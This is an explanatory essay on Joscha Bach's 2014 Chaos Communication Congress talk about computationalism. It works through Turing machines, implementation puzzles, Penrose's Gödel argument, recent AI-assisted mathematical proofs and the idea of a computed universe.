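# Joscha Bach's talk "From Computation to Consciousness" (31C3, 2014)

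## The talk, its speaker and the ideas it assumes

"From Computation to Consciousness" is a one-hour lecture on the nature of mind by the German cognitive scientist and AI researcher Joscha Bach. He gave it in Hamburg on 28 December 2014 at the 31st Chaos Communication Congress (31C3), the yearly meeting of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. According to the congress programme, he spoke in English at 11:30 a.m. in Saal 2, as part of the science track.

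Bach argued that a mind is an information-processing system, and that a brain matters for the processing it carries out, not for its biology or chemistry. He also held that our picture of the physical universe has become computational. He thought the best way to learn how minds work is to write theories of mind as computer programs and run them, which is what he meant by building artificial intelligence.

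Bach had first spoken at the congress a year earlier. In *From Computation to Consciousness*, Bach (2020) described the audience as hackers and explained that he kept coming back because the format freed him from academic habits and let him express ideas he would not have set down anywhere else. The talk is closer to a sketch of a worldview than to a journal article. It suited listeners who write software and know from daily work that the same program can run on very different machines.

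Bach set out the argument of the 2014 talk in the programme abstract and in short notes he posted in January 2015. Every claim credited to that talk comes from those texts, and statements he made in other years are given with their dates.

### One question in place of another

The abstract opens with an old question, "How can the physical universe give rise to a mind?" Bach calls this question confusing and proposes to ask instead what kind of information-processing system the mind is, and how it is computed.

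The old question is confusing because it treats matter and mind as separate and asks how to get from one to the other. In his 2018 congress talk *The Ghost in the Machine*, Bach went through the traditional answers and named a difficulty with each. Dualists hold that a physical and a mental world exist side by side, but physics is causally closed, meaning that anything that moves a body is itself part of physics, so it is hard to see how a separate mind could move one. Idealists hold that only the mental world exists, as the dream of some higher mind, but they then have to explain that higher mind. Materialists hold that only the physical world exists and that it somehow produces the mental one, but they still have to explain how.

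The new question has a form familiar to programmers. To understand computer chess, people ask how a program represents the board, how it chooses a move, and how a particular chip carries out that procedure, rather than how silicon gives rise to chess. Bach wants to treat the mind the same way, first specifying what it does and then explaining the mechanism. An answer of this kind can be shown to fail, because a program built to the specification may not do what minds do.

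Replacing the old question with the new one assumes that the mind processes information and that this is what needs explaining about it, which a sceptic will dispute. Someone could study a full specification of colour vision and still wonder why there is anything it is like to see red. The new wording therefore cannot serve as an argument for Bach's view. It makes more sense as a research proposal, to be judged by whether the resulting programs explain perception, memory and feeling.

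### Bach in 2014

According to the biography in the Chaos Communication Congress' listing for *From Computation to Consciousness* (2014), Bach studied computer science and philosophy in Berlin and New Zealand, earned a doctorate from the Institute of Cognitive Science in Osnabrück, founded some IT companies, and was working at the MIT Media Lab and at Harvard at the time. Braceras, Chunias and Martin (2020), in *Report Concerning Jeffrey Epstein's Interactions with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology*, which MIT commissioned from a law firm, found that the Media Lab hired Bach in large part because Epstein, a convicted sex offender, subsidised the cost by donating $300,000 for Bach's research in 2013 and 2014.

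In *How to Build a Mind*, his 2013 congress talk, Bach complained that most AI research had turned to applications such as robotics and statistical machine learning. He called that work useful and intellectually challenging, but said it addressed a different question from how the mind works. He placed himself in a smaller movement that builds complete cognitive architectures and tests each one as a whole.

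MicroPsi, his contribution to that movement, is a program that models an entire agent with needs, memory, perception and moods. It builds on the Psi theory of the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, one of Bach's doctoral supervisors. The agent has a fixed set of demands, which are bodily (such as water and food), social (signs of acceptance) and cognitive (reducing uncertainty and gaining competence). Each demand has a target value, and the agent registers an urge in proportion to the gap between the current value and the target. A motive consists of an urge and a situation that would relieve it, and the agent acts on the motive that best combines a strong urge with a good chance of success. A threshold keeps it from switching goals at every small change. The agent's knowledge is stored in a network of nodes through which activation spreads, and it learns from signals of pleasure and distress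 which actions serve which demands. Emotion is a state of the whole system rather than a separate module, and consists of how aroused the agent is at a given moment, how readily it changes goals and how finely it processes what it perceives.

By 2014 Bach had spent more than ten years doing what the talk recommends, and his experience shows a difficulty with the recommendation. Psi theory has many free parameters, and most of its predictions are qualitative. Researchers have fitted its model of emotion to the behaviour of human subjects, but a model with enough free parameters can fit a wide range of behaviour. Bach replied in 2013 that a system as complex as the mind needs many free variables, and that some psychologists insist on testing one hypothesis at a time, which physicists do not do. His reply is fair up to a point, but a running program proves only that its author left no gaps in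 the specification, not that human minds meet it.

### The series that took the talk's name

The 2014 lecture was the second in a run of congress talks, and its title later became the title of the series. In the first (2013), Bach set out specifications for a cognitive architecture and urged the audience to take up AI themselves. *Computational Meta-Psychology* (2015) covered how individuals and societies construct meaning, and how emotion and love can subvert rational computation. In *Machine Dreams* (2016), he described everyday experience as a dream that the brain generates and the senses constrain, and discussed his conductor theory of consciousness. *The Ghost in the Machine* (2018), whose announcement already used the series title, dealt with perception, agency and selfhood in a computational system like the brain. After large language models arrived, he asked in *Synthetic Sentience*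 (2023) whether AI can become conscious and how current models differ from human and animal minds. *Self Models of Loving Grace* (2024) covered the self and its identity, and what it would mean for a machine to feel.

In 2016, Bach described the 2014 talk as the one about the mind's computational foundations. Those foundations are a few ideas from 1930s mathematics, and the talk's argument is hard to follow without them.

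### States, rules and Turing machines

A *state* is a description of a system at one moment, complete enough to fix what the system does next. A *transition rule* assigns to each state the state that follows it. If s(t) is the state at step t and f is the rule, then

s(t + 1) = f(s(t)),

and a computation is the sequence of states that results from applying f again and again. A German traffic light is a small example. It has four states (red, red with amber, green, amber), and its rule leads from each to the next and from the last back to the first. The description contains nothing about lamps or wiring. A person with coloured flags could go through the same states by the same rule.

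In 2018 Bach applied this pair of notions to things in general. He said that we cannot observe the whole universe, so we divide it into things, each of which is a small set of possible states with a function that leads from one state to another. A thing is deterministic if its function gives the same result every time.

The *Turing machine*, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936, is the standard model of what such step-by-step processes can achieve. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out in *Hypercomputation* that a "computer" in 1936 was a human assistant who calculated by rote, and that Turing's machine is an idealised version of this clerk with paper and pencil. The machine's paper is an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite alphabet. A head reads one square at a time, can overwrite it, and can move one square left or right. The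 machine's instructions form a finite table. It is always in one of a finite number of internal states, which correspond to the clerk's place in the instructions.

A table with three lines is enough to add one to a binary number. The head starts on the rightmost digit, and the only internal state the machine needs has the name "carry":

| Internal state | Symbol under the head | Symbol to write | What happens next |
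|---|---|---|---|
| carry | 1 | 0 | move one square left, remain in "carry" |
| carry | 0 | 1 | stop |
| carry | blank | 1 | stop |

If the machine starts with 1011 on the tape, which is eleven in binary, the head changes the last 1 to 0 and moves left, then does the same with the next 1. It then reads a 0, replaces it with 1 and stops, leaving 1100, which is twelve. At each step, the state of the whole machine consists of the symbols on the tape, the position of the head and the internal state, and the table gives the transition rule.

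Turing also showed that a single machine of this type can imitate all the others if its tape holds a description of the machine to imitate. In 2013, Bach illustrated this with a Commodore 64 running inside a Mac that runs inside a PC. The Commodore 64 goes through its usual states whatever hardware is at the bottom. But Turing proved that no such machine can work out, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop.

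At about the same time, the American logician Alonzo Church defined computation without using a machine. His lambda calculus consists entirely of substitution in strings of symbols, and Bach joked in 2013 that "copy and paste" would have been a less frightening name. An expression marks one of its variables as replaceable, and when the expression is given an argument, the argument replaces that variable wherever it appears. For example, if y is the marked variable, the expression yy and the argument ab yield abab. The lambda calculus can compute exactly what Turing machines can, because a Turing machine can carry out the substitutions and the lambda calculus can calculate the next state of any Turing machine. Mathematicians have since proved that many other definitions of computation are equivalent to these two.

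The *Church–Turing thesis* generalises from this record. It holds that no step-by-step method of calculation, including those not yet invented, can compute anything a Turing machine cannot. Bach said in 2013 that nobody can prove the thesis, because somebody might always come up with a new method that does more. The evidence for it is that nobody has done so. He added that the equivalence assumes unlimited memory and time. With fixed limits on both, a lambda calculus may compute some functions that a Turing machine under similar limits cannot, and vice versa.

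In Copeland's reading of Turing, the Church-Turing thesis is about what a clerk can calculate by following instructions. It doesn't settle whether everything a brain does, as a physical organ, stays within the clerk's limits. Hypercomputation, the computing of something that no Turing machine can compute, is therefore conceivable even if the thesis is true, and Bach needs a separate argument to rule it out for minds.

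### Weak and strong computationalism

In the 2014 abstract, Bach defines computationalism as the notion that minds "can and have to be modeled as computational". "Can" means that some program would reproduce what a mind does, and "have to" means that a description in other terms, such as chemical ones, would miss what makes it a mind. This definition is the weak form of computationalism. In the strong form, the mind is a computer, and a physical mechanism implements it.

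A person can hold the weak view and reject the strong one. Meteorologists model storms on computers, and may think there is no other way to predict them, without believing that a storm is a computer or that the model produces real rain. But a program that simulates adding two numbers does add them. Much of the dispute about strong computationalism is about whether a simulated mind would be a real mind, as simulated addition is real addition, or only a model of one, like a simulated storm.

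Bach defined weak and strong computationalism differently in his 2013 talk. There, "weak computationalism" was the idea that minds are computer programs, realised in the configuration of the nervous system, which is roughly what he called the strong form a year later. "Strong computationalism" was the much larger claim that the universe itself computes, and that both mind and matter are constructed out of information. The 2014 abstract calls this universal computationalism. The separate name is an improvement, because the claim about minds does not depend on the claim about the universe. A mind could be a computer whether or not the universe is one, just as a laptop is.

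## The argument that a mind is a computation

Bach's abstract moves from a new definition of "machine" to the conclusion that minds are computational. He wrote it as a short announcement, and several of its steps are assertions. As a list of premises, the argument in the Chaos Communication Congress programme looks like this:

1. A machine is any stable causal arrangement that makes regular changes to its environment. (Bach stipulates this and supports it with examples.)
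2. The physical universe is a machine in this sense, and minds are part of the universe. (He assumes this, and expects many sceptics to accept it.)
3. What matters about a brain, for understanding the mind, is what it implements, and not its biology, chemistry or structure. (He asserts this without argument.)
4. What the brain implements is information processing of a very specific kind. (He asserts this too.)
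5. A mind is therefore a computational system. (This follows if all information processing is computation.)
6. A theory of mind can therefore take the form of a program, and people can test it by running it. (This follows only if a Turing machine can do the processing.)

Bach redefines "machine" because many people find it unconvincing, or even offensive, to call a mind a machine. He thinks they imagine parts that push and pull against each other, and that computer science has replaced this idea of a machine. His broader definition includes financial, social and ecological machines, and also cellular automata, which are mathematical grids whose cells change according to the states of their neighbours.

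Under the wider definition, calling the mind a machine is no longer offensive, but it is also much less informative. The water cycle is a machine by this definition, so calling the mind one means little more than that it behaves in a regular way. Bach also describes machines as "a way of conceptualizing regular processes". That makes being a machine partly a matter of how people choose to describe a thing, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that the mind actually is a computer. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about what a brain implements.

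### One machine in relays and marbles

A very small machine can illustrate what it means to implement something. It reads a string of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time, and tracks whether it has read an even or an odd number of 1s. It starts in the state Even because it has read no 1s yet, and zero is an even number.

| Current state | Next state after a 0 | Next state after a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | Odd |
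| Odd | Odd | Even |

On the input 1011, the machine starts in Even, moves to Odd at the first 1, stays in Odd at the 0, returns to Even at the second 1 and ends in Odd at the third. The string has three 1s, so Odd is correct.

An electrician could build this machine from an impulse relay, the kind of switch that controls the lights in many stairwells. Each pulse of current flips the switch, which then stays in position. A pulse stands for 1, a pause for 0, and a closed switch for Odd. A toymaker could build it from a wooden rocker in a marble run. Each falling marble tips the rocker to the other side, so a marble stands for 1, a gap for 0, and a rocker leaning right for Odd. The table is enough to explain why both devices give the same result for 1011, even though one runs on current and the other on gravity. Gamez, in *Computation Theories of Consciousness*, describes a real computer made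 of soap film, which contracts between pins and so finds a short path connecting them.

Tracking odd and even is *substrate independent*, since anything that obeys the table does it. Bach's argument works only if minds are substrate independent too, and the example cannot prove that they are. Many properties depend on the material. For example, the relay is magnetic but the wooden rocker is not. A critic who thinks experience needs living matter will say that minds are more like magnetism than like tracking odd and even.

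The usual argument that a mind is a computation is a thought experiment, which the computer scientist Aaronson presents as the common view among his colleagues in his 2016 talk *Can computers become conscious?*. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, so it is hard to say when consciousness would end. If it faded slowly, the person would keep describing vivid colours while losing the experience of them. The thought experiment makes substrate independence plausible, but it assumes that a chip can do everything that matters about a neuron, which a sceptic may deny.

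Aaronson points out that people know how to copy a program, rerun it and move it to other hardware, but nobody knows how to do any of this with a brain. Substrate independence is therefore still a prediction for brains. If a good enough copy had to reproduce the brain's exact quantum state, copying would be impossible, because the no-cloning theorem rules out copying an unknown quantum state. Whether a mind depends on such fine detail is an open question.

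### Does a rock run the program?

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that saying an object "implements" a computation tells us almost nothing about the object. He offered a proof that every ordinary physical object implements every *finite-state automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of states, like the one that tracks odd and even.

The philosopher Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Radiation and gravity from outside constantly affect a rock, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. We can call the rock's conditions during five successive minutes r1 to r5, and label r1 and r4 "Even" and r2, r3 and r5 "Odd". The rock then passes through Even, Odd, Odd, Even, Odd, as the relay does on 1011. With enough labels, the same method matches the rock to a run of any program, including the program of a mind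 if there is one.

If Putnam is right, and running the right program is enough to have a mind, then rocks have minds. *Computation Implementation Cognition* adds that a brain would implement infinitely many programs at once, so its owner should have all possible minds. Antognini argues in a blog post that whether a hot iron bar runs a given program depends on how an observer interprets its atoms, but that whether somebody is conscious does not depend on any observer.

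Chalmers replies that Putnam's labels match only one run of the machine. Suppose a tap on the rock counts as a 1 and a pause as a 0. On the input 1111, the relay goes through Even, Odd, Even, Odd, Even. If taps don't affect the rock, it again goes through Even, Odd, Odd, Even, Odd, which is wrong from the third state onwards. If taps do affect it, it enters conditions that have no label. Even if nobody ever gives the relay 1111, it is still true that the relay would have handled that input correctly. Philosophers call such claims about what would have happened *counterfactuals*. Chalmers therefore requires that *every* entry in the table hold. Whenever the system is in a state with a given label and receives a given input, it must reliably move to a state with the right next label. Bach's definition of a machine as a stable causal arrangement fits this reply well, since labels chosen after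 the event are neither stable nor causal.

But Chalmers concedes that his condition still admits too many systems. If a pen writes each incoming symbol on a strip of paper, the strip reads 1011 after the input 1011. Suppose someone labels every strip with an odd number of 1s "Odd" and all the others "Even". The strip then satisfies the whole table for every possible input, although it only stores symbols and the person who chose the labels did the counting. Chalmers uses the same method to show a result he calls counterintuitive: a device that always outputs zero can implement a program that tests whether numbers are prime and then outputs zero whatever it finds. The device needs only a memory for its inputs and a dial that stays where someone sets it.

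His remedy is to use a *combinatorial-state automaton*, in which a state consists of many parts and the rules specify how each part changes in response to the others. A physical system implements it only if each part has its own region of the system and the regions affect one another in the way the rules require. The remedy does not help with the odd-or-even machine, which has only one part. But a model of a brain would have billions of parts, and a strip of paper would not implement it because the squares on the strip do not affect one another.

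Gamez is not persuaded, and holds that nobody has a workable theory of implementation. In one of his examples, 24 bits of computer memory change. Someone who reads them eight at a time in the standard code sees "red" become "sun", while someone who reads them six at a time in another code sees "ruin" become "raid", and neither reading is the correct one. This is a good argument that physics does not determine what symbols stand for, but it is weaker against Chalmers, because both readers can agree on which bits changed and on how other bits would have changed.

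Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, grants that a rock would respond wrongly to inputs it never receives, but denies that this could matter to experience. He imagines a robot whose program supposedly gives it experiences, and which looks at a red square the whole time. Because its input never varies, many branches of the program never run. An engineer deletes these branches one by one, until the robot can only step through a fixed sequence, as the rock does. (When the odd-or-even machine runs on 1011, it never reads a 0 while in Even, so deleting the entry for that case would not change the run.) If responses to unused inputs matter to experience, then one of the deletions must alter or end the robot's experience of red, although the engineer removed only code that was not running. Bishop finds this implausible. He concludes that if running a program were enough for experience,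 every rock would have experiences too.

Chalmers compares a system that can go only one way to a wind-up toy, and he thinks cognition requires being able to function in more than one way. Bishop answers with a robot whose broken camera link leaves a red square permanently in its image memory. He thinks the robot's experience would stay the same even though it can no longer respond to what is in front of it. Chalmers had already discussed a similar case, a person whose senses have all failed. That person's brain would still respond to direct stimulation, and so would the robot, so Bishop's example does not remove every counterfactual. The deletions are a harder case for Chalmers because they do remove every counterfactual.

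The blogger behind Conscious Entities, discussing a similar thought experiment by Mark Muhlestein, once favoured a different test: whether each state causes the next in an appropriate way. He admitted that he had trouble explaining which causal relations would qualify.

Bishop's deletions are no problem for counting. What a system computes depends partly on what it would do in other circumstances, so a machine with a missing entry no longer tracks odd and even, even if it gives the right answers today. The deletions are harder to dismiss for experience, which seems to depend on what is happening now. Chalmers's reply allows Bach to say that a brain implements programs that a rock does not, and so to test theories of memory or perception by writing them as programs. It gives much less support to the claim that running the right program is sufficient for experience.

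### Why the question turns on hypercomputation

A mind could process information in a way that no program can reproduce. Bach addresses this possibility, called hypercomputation, in one sentence of the abstract. He writes that under universal computationalism, the question of what sort of thing minds are becomes whether hypercomputation is possible and, if not, which classes of computation minds use.

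Bach's reasoning seems to be that if the whole universe computes, then a mind computes too, as part of it. If nothing in the universe can compute more than a Turing machine, then neither can a brain, and researchers only have to find out which computations it carries out. But if some physical process can compute more, brains may use it, and a program may never do what they do.

The best-known task beyond any Turing machine is working out which programs eventually stop, known as the *halting problem*. The proof is short:

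- Suppose a machine H solves it. Given any program and any input, H correctly answers "stops" or "runs forever".
- Use H to build a machine D. Given the text of a program P, D has H work out whether P stops when its input is P's own text. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs forever", D stops.
- Give D its own text. If D stops, H must have answered "runs forever", which is wrong. If D runs forever, H must have answered "stops", which is also wrong.
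- So H gives at least one wrong answer, which contradicts the assumption.

Copeland suggests several abilities that could let a machine do more than Turing's clerk, such as taking in new data during the calculation, changing the rules along the way, or having a basic operation that no clerk could carry out. He considers it an open empirical question whether anyone will ever observe such a machine.

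Bach expects the answer to be no. In 2018, he described computation as the part of mathematics in which people have to construct whatever they say exists, and pointed out that nobody can construct an infinity. He concluded that human minds are "probably" computational machines. He was less cautious in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Joscha Bach and Anthony Aguirre on Digital Physics* (2021), where he said most people agree that some automaton can describe any system that changes over time. The physicist Anthony Aguirre replied that this was not clear, since physicists work with continuous quantities all the time. Bach's earlier "probably" is easier to defend. The difficulty of constructing infinities is a reason to doubt that hypercomputers exist, but we need physics to find out what physical processes do.

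### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose thinks that mathematicians already do something no Turing machine can do. He starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about *formal systems*, which are sets of axioms and rules of inference that a machine can apply. The theorem implies that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved and cannot prove its own consistency. Penrose argues that people can nevertheless see that the unproved statements are true.

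*Uncomputability in the work of Alan Turing and Roger Penrose* points out that the argument also works with Turing machines. In that form it is a close relative of the halting proof:

1. Suppose a program A contains every method by which mathematicians can establish that a program runs forever. Given the text of a program P, A stops only if it has established that P runs forever on its own text.
2. Suppose also that A is sound, meaning that it never establishes anything false.
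3. Give A its own text. If A stopped, it would have established that it runs forever, which would be false. So A runs forever.
4. A mathematician who follows this reasoning knows that A runs forever on its own text, and A can never establish it.
5. So A does not contain every method that mathematicians have, and the same goes for any other program in its place.

Penrose concludes that human understanding is not computable. Since he also thinks the brain is physical, his view requires physics to contain something no Turing machine can simulate. He looks for it in a future theory of gravity and quantum mechanics, with effects on microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons.

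The argument's weak point is its assumption that A is sound. A mathematician who does not know this can conclude only that if A is sound, it runs forever, and a program can reach that conclusion too. Aaronson raised this objection in May 2016, when he replied to Penrose at a symposium in Minnesota. He said that he cannot just see which formal systems are consistent. He is very confident about the usual axioms of arithmetic, thinks the usual axioms of set theory seem consistent, and has no idea whether they remain so when someone adds a certain very strong axiom about infinite sets. He reaches these judgments by trial and error, and Gödel's theorem does not stop a program from doing the same. Turing had already given essentially this answer. Wrigley's *Gödel and the nature of the mind* also denies that the theorems make the mind non-computational. Aaronson's reply defeats the argument as it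 stands but leaves open whether minds are computable.

At the same symposium, Penrose suggested dropping Gödel and arguing from evolution. A special algorithm for finding mathematical truths would not have helped anyone escape a sabre-toothed tiger. Natural selection must therefore have produced a general capacity for understanding, which in his view is not algorithmic. Aaronson answered that claims that something could not have evolved have often been wrong in biology. Penrose's argument also gives no reason why a general capacity for understanding could not be an algorithm, which is the point in dispute.

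Aaronson admires Penrose for naming a physical property that would set brains apart from computers, which he thinks every sceptic about AI should do and almost none has done. But he sees no good reason to believe that any physical process solves uncomputable problems, and he adds that a device that solved the halting problem would seem just as "robotic" as a Turing machine. This last remark also raises a problem for Bach. If hypercomputation would not make consciousness less mysterious, ruling it out will not either, and Bach's question about hypercomputation concerns what minds can do rather than why they feel anything.

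### Mathematical proofs by AI in 2026

One of Penrose's claims is easier to test. In Times Higher Education's *The ascendancy of man*, he called it "simply wrong" to think that neural networks will develop qualities that look like human understanding if they are trained enough.

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude, the company's language model, had tried and failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. A research version did improve a longstanding result on a related problem. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Claude (quoted in Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer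 check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several checking programs (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Two months earlier, an internal OpenAI model had solved another famous open problem, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes the result as a proof that the equations are fatally flawed.

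The Riemann proof does not refute Penrose's argument from Gödel. A Lean proof is a derivation from fixed axioms, and with unlimited time a machine could find any such derivation by checking all possible proofs in order of length. Penrose's argument is about truths that the machine's own system cannot prove, and the Riemann hypothesis turned out not to be one of them.

Penrose's claim about neural networks now looks much weaker. A blind search would not reach a proof of 17 million lines in the lifetime of the universe, so something had to pick out promising ideas, which is a large part of what people call mathematical insight. Alpöge did some of that work himself, so the credit is hard to divide. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and that he called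 it unreadable. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet have an explanation they can follow, and a defender of Penrose could call this proof without understanding.

Aaronson answered that defence in 2016. If the claim is that a computer may report seeing a mathematical truth but only a person *really* sees it, he said, then the argument no longer needs the axioms of arithmetic and could equally use the taste of a fresh strawberry.

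## The computed universe and the observer inside it

Bach's second major claim in 2014 was that physics already looks like computation. He writes in his abstract for the Chaos Communication Congress programme that the foundational theories of physics "are concerned with how the universe is computed". Penrose, by contrast, expects a future physics to contain something that no program can reproduce.

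In Newton's mechanics, for example, the state is the position and velocity of every particle at one moment, and the laws of motion determine the state at any later moment. In Clearer Thinking's *Is the universe a computer?* (2022), an interview with the mathematician Spencer Greenberg, Bach said that quantum mechanics has the same form. Its state is a vector, a list of numbers from which physicists calculate the probability of each measurement result, and an equation gives the vector at later times.

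Both theories fit the idea of a computed universe imperfectly, because time flows continuously in them and no state has a "next" one, whereas a computation goes in steps. Standard quantum mechanics also gives only probabilities for measurement results. Anyone who thinks the universe literally computes must suppose that the steps are too small to detect, and must also account for chance.

### From cellular automata to atoms of space

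Konrad Zuse, the German engineer who completed the programmable Z3 computer in 1941, proposed in his 1969 book *Rechnender Raum* ("Calculating Space") that the universe might be a cellular automaton. A particle would then be a pattern that moves across the grid of cells.

The American computer scientist Edward Fredkin worked on a difficulty with this picture. The basic laws of physics run backwards as well as forwards, but most automata destroy information as they go. Fredkin's remedy was to let a cell's next value depend on its last two values:

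s(t + 1) = g(s(t)) ⊕ s(t − 1)

Here g is any rule that depends on the cell and its neighbours, and ⊕ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match. Swapping s(t + 1) and s(t − 1) leaves the equation true, so the same rule recovers the past from the future.

In *What Is Consciousness?*, Stephen Wolfram (2021) describes a universe with no fixed grid, made of a huge collection of "atoms of space" and a rule that keeps updating the relations between them. Most of what happens in this universe is *computationally irreducible*, meaning that there is no faster way to find the result than to run every step. But there are pockets of reducibility, which observers use to form simpler descriptions. For example, astronomers can predict an eclipse a century ahead without following every atom in the Moon.

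Zuse, Fredkin and Wolfram did not identify the rule that produces our universe. Their work makes a computed universe conceivable but is not evidence that we live in one.

### Three claims that sound alike

"Physics is computational" can mean several things, and an argument for one of them may do nothing for the others.

| Claim | Applied to the planet Mars | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
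| Computers can simulate physics | A program can calculate where Mars will be | A physical process that no program can approximate |
| Information processing is the best description of physics | A theory of states and rules explains the orbit better than any rival | A rival theory that explains more |
| The universe is a computation | Mars computes its orbit by moving | Hard to say |

The success of computer models supports the claim about simulation, but it doesn't show that Mars or a storm solves equations. Universal computationalism is the claim in the bottom row. Bach moves towards it in his abstract without arguing for going beyond the other two claims.

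### Mathematics and computation

In his 2014 congress talk, Bach said that nothing is mathematical, disagreeing with the many physicists who have called mathematics the language of nature. Mathematicians choose a few axioms, and infinitely many statements follow, most of which nobody can compute. A computation, by contrast, needs something to carry out each step. He called mathematics "the kingdom of specification" and computation "the kingdom of implementation". In his view, only computation can exist, and it is always finite.

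His example in 2022 was pi, which mathematicians treat as a value with infinitely many digits. Bach treats it as a procedure that yields as many digits as there is time for. If the machine runs on sunlight, the last digit arrives when the sun burns out. He concluded that no process in nature can depend on all the digits, and he rejected continuous space for the same reason, since it would contain infinitely many points. Greenberg pointed out that mathematicians call a number computable if an algorithm can deliver its first N digits for any N, which makes pi computable. Bach answered that an approximation is useless where the distant digits affect the result. Greenberg remained undecided whether the universe is computable.

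This claim is right about machines that people can build, as is Bach's 2018 remark that nobody can construct an infinity, but it may not hold for nature. A soap bubble, for example, becomes round without calculating pi. Bach's argument shows what a computed universe would have to be like, but gives no independent reason to think that ours is one.

### One state at a time

When Bach posted the recording of the talk in January 2015, he asked how anyone can experience anything if the universe computes us and is only ever in one state. He reasoned that experience takes a sequence of states, because even retrieving a memory and becoming aware of it is a process.

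A toy universe makes the puzzle easier to examine. It contains only a clock and a recorder. At each step the clock goes up by one and the recorder copies the clock's previous value. With the clock first and the recorder second, the rule is f(c, r) = (c + 1, c), and the history begins

(0, blank) → (1, 0) → (2, 1) → (3, 2).

If this universe stops for a billion years at (2, 1), the next state is still (3, 2), because the rule uses only the current state. The pause doesn't change any later state either. Bach said in 2015 that we could not notice if our own universe stopped computing. In 2022 he gave the example of somebody living inside the computer game Minecraft, who slows down when the game does and so sees nothing unusual. A pause is undetectable only if everything stops together. If only the recorder stalled, the clock would move on alone and produce (3, 1), a state that the normal history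 never contains.

The recorder also always lags one step behind the clock. When the clock reads 3, the recorder holds 2. But a universe that *began* at (3, 2) would have the same 2 in its recorder, even though its clock had never shown a 2. Whether that number is a memory depends on the universe's history, which can't be determined from its current state alone.

This is why Bach rejected "I think, therefore I am" as a certainty about the present moment. Descartes held that a person cannot be wrong about existing while thinking about it. Bach replied that noticing and interpreting the thought "I seem to exist" takes a long computation. By the time the thinker reaches the conclusion, the state it describes has passed, so the thinker has to assume that the earlier steps took place and were remembered correctly. A defender of Descartes can answer that a thought that takes time is still a thought,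 and that Bach's doubt takes time too. That seems right, but it rescues the certainty only for a process spread over time, not for the single instant Bach was talking about.

Bach's 2015 note ends by asking how to resolve the puzzle. He came closest to an answer in 2026, in a podcast interview with Jim Rutt, *EP 334 Worldviews*. Rutt had brought up the block universe, in which past, present and future all exist together, and could not see how 13.8 billion years of development fitted into it. Bach compared the universe to a program. A printout shows the whole program at once, but the processor running it goes through one state at a time. Observers are like the processor, and they pass through states that appear to contain memories of earlier ones.

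On this account, an experience belongs to a sequence of states, as a melody belongs to a sequence of notes, and no single state has to contain it. This removes the contradiction but creates new problems. If only the present state exists, most of the sequence that makes up an experience no longer does. If all the states exist together, as on the printout, the sequence is complete, but it is hard to say what "stopping" the universe would mean, since the pause would need a second kind of time outside the program.

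What happens within a step raises a further difficulty. A processor that can change only one number at a time would go from (2, 1) to (2, 2) and then to (3, 2), updating the recorder first. Anyone who looked only at completed steps would see the same history as before. *A Mind Cannot Be Smeared Across Time* (2026) discusses such cases, in which two systems look identical at one level of description but differ underneath. It holds that experience may depend on when and how a computation happens as well as on what it computes, because the ingredients of one apparent moment may be scattered over many smaller ones. Bach could reply that nobody inside would notice the scattering. But the pause argument concerns what an inhabitant can record and report, and the two sides would disagree about whether experience could differ while every record stays the same.

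### What reaches a mind

An observer inside a computed universe also cannot see the machinery. In 2015 Bach drew on his work with football-playing robots, which used bits from their sensors to update a model of the pitch. Because robots are heavy and expensive, his team also wrote a simulated pitch that produced much the same data, and connected the robots' control programs to it. The programs worked just as well. A robot's program has access only to the data at its interface, and Bach thinks the same is true of human minds, since a brain receives only signals from nerves.

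He then asked what the best possible model of the world would be for such a robot, and credited the answer to the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who worked it out in the 1960s. Solomonoff's method considers every program that would produce the data so far and gives each a weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits. It then combines the programs' predictions of what comes next according to these weights. A program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1,024 of the weight, which is a precise form of the advice to prefer simple explanations. No computer can carry out the method in full, because that would require solving the halting problem, so real minds can only approximate it.

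The method finds programs that predict the data, but it cannot establish that the universe *is* one of them. In the robot example, the same data came from a real pitch and from a simulated one. Bach's account of what minds can know therefore supports using computation to describe the universe much better than it supports the claim that the universe is a computation.

### "To be real means to be implemented"

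Bach's later statements alternate between these two claims. In 2022 he told Greenberg that a thing exists to the degree that it is implemented. In this view, a table exists only roughly, because it has no exact boundary with the atoms around it. By 2026 he had a shorter formula, "to be real means to be implemented", which he applied to money. He argued that money is real because it is a causal pattern that drives behaviour and sustains itself, and that a stock market could run on computers without anybody believing in it.

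The formula works well for money, which people and computers implement, and for computers, which atoms implement. It is less clear what implements the universe. In 2022 Bach answered that the universe exists if some causal structure regularly gives rise to our observations, and that this amounts to an implementation of some sort. On this account, "implemented" means little more than "there is a causal structure", so a physicist with no interest in computation could accept the claim.

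In the conversation with Rutt he also called computation "an epistemological position", meaning a statement about the languages in which minds and sciences describe reality. He said that a computational universe need not be a simulation that somebody built. But in the same conversation he spoke of observers "being computed by the universe", which is again the stronger claim that the universe itself computes.

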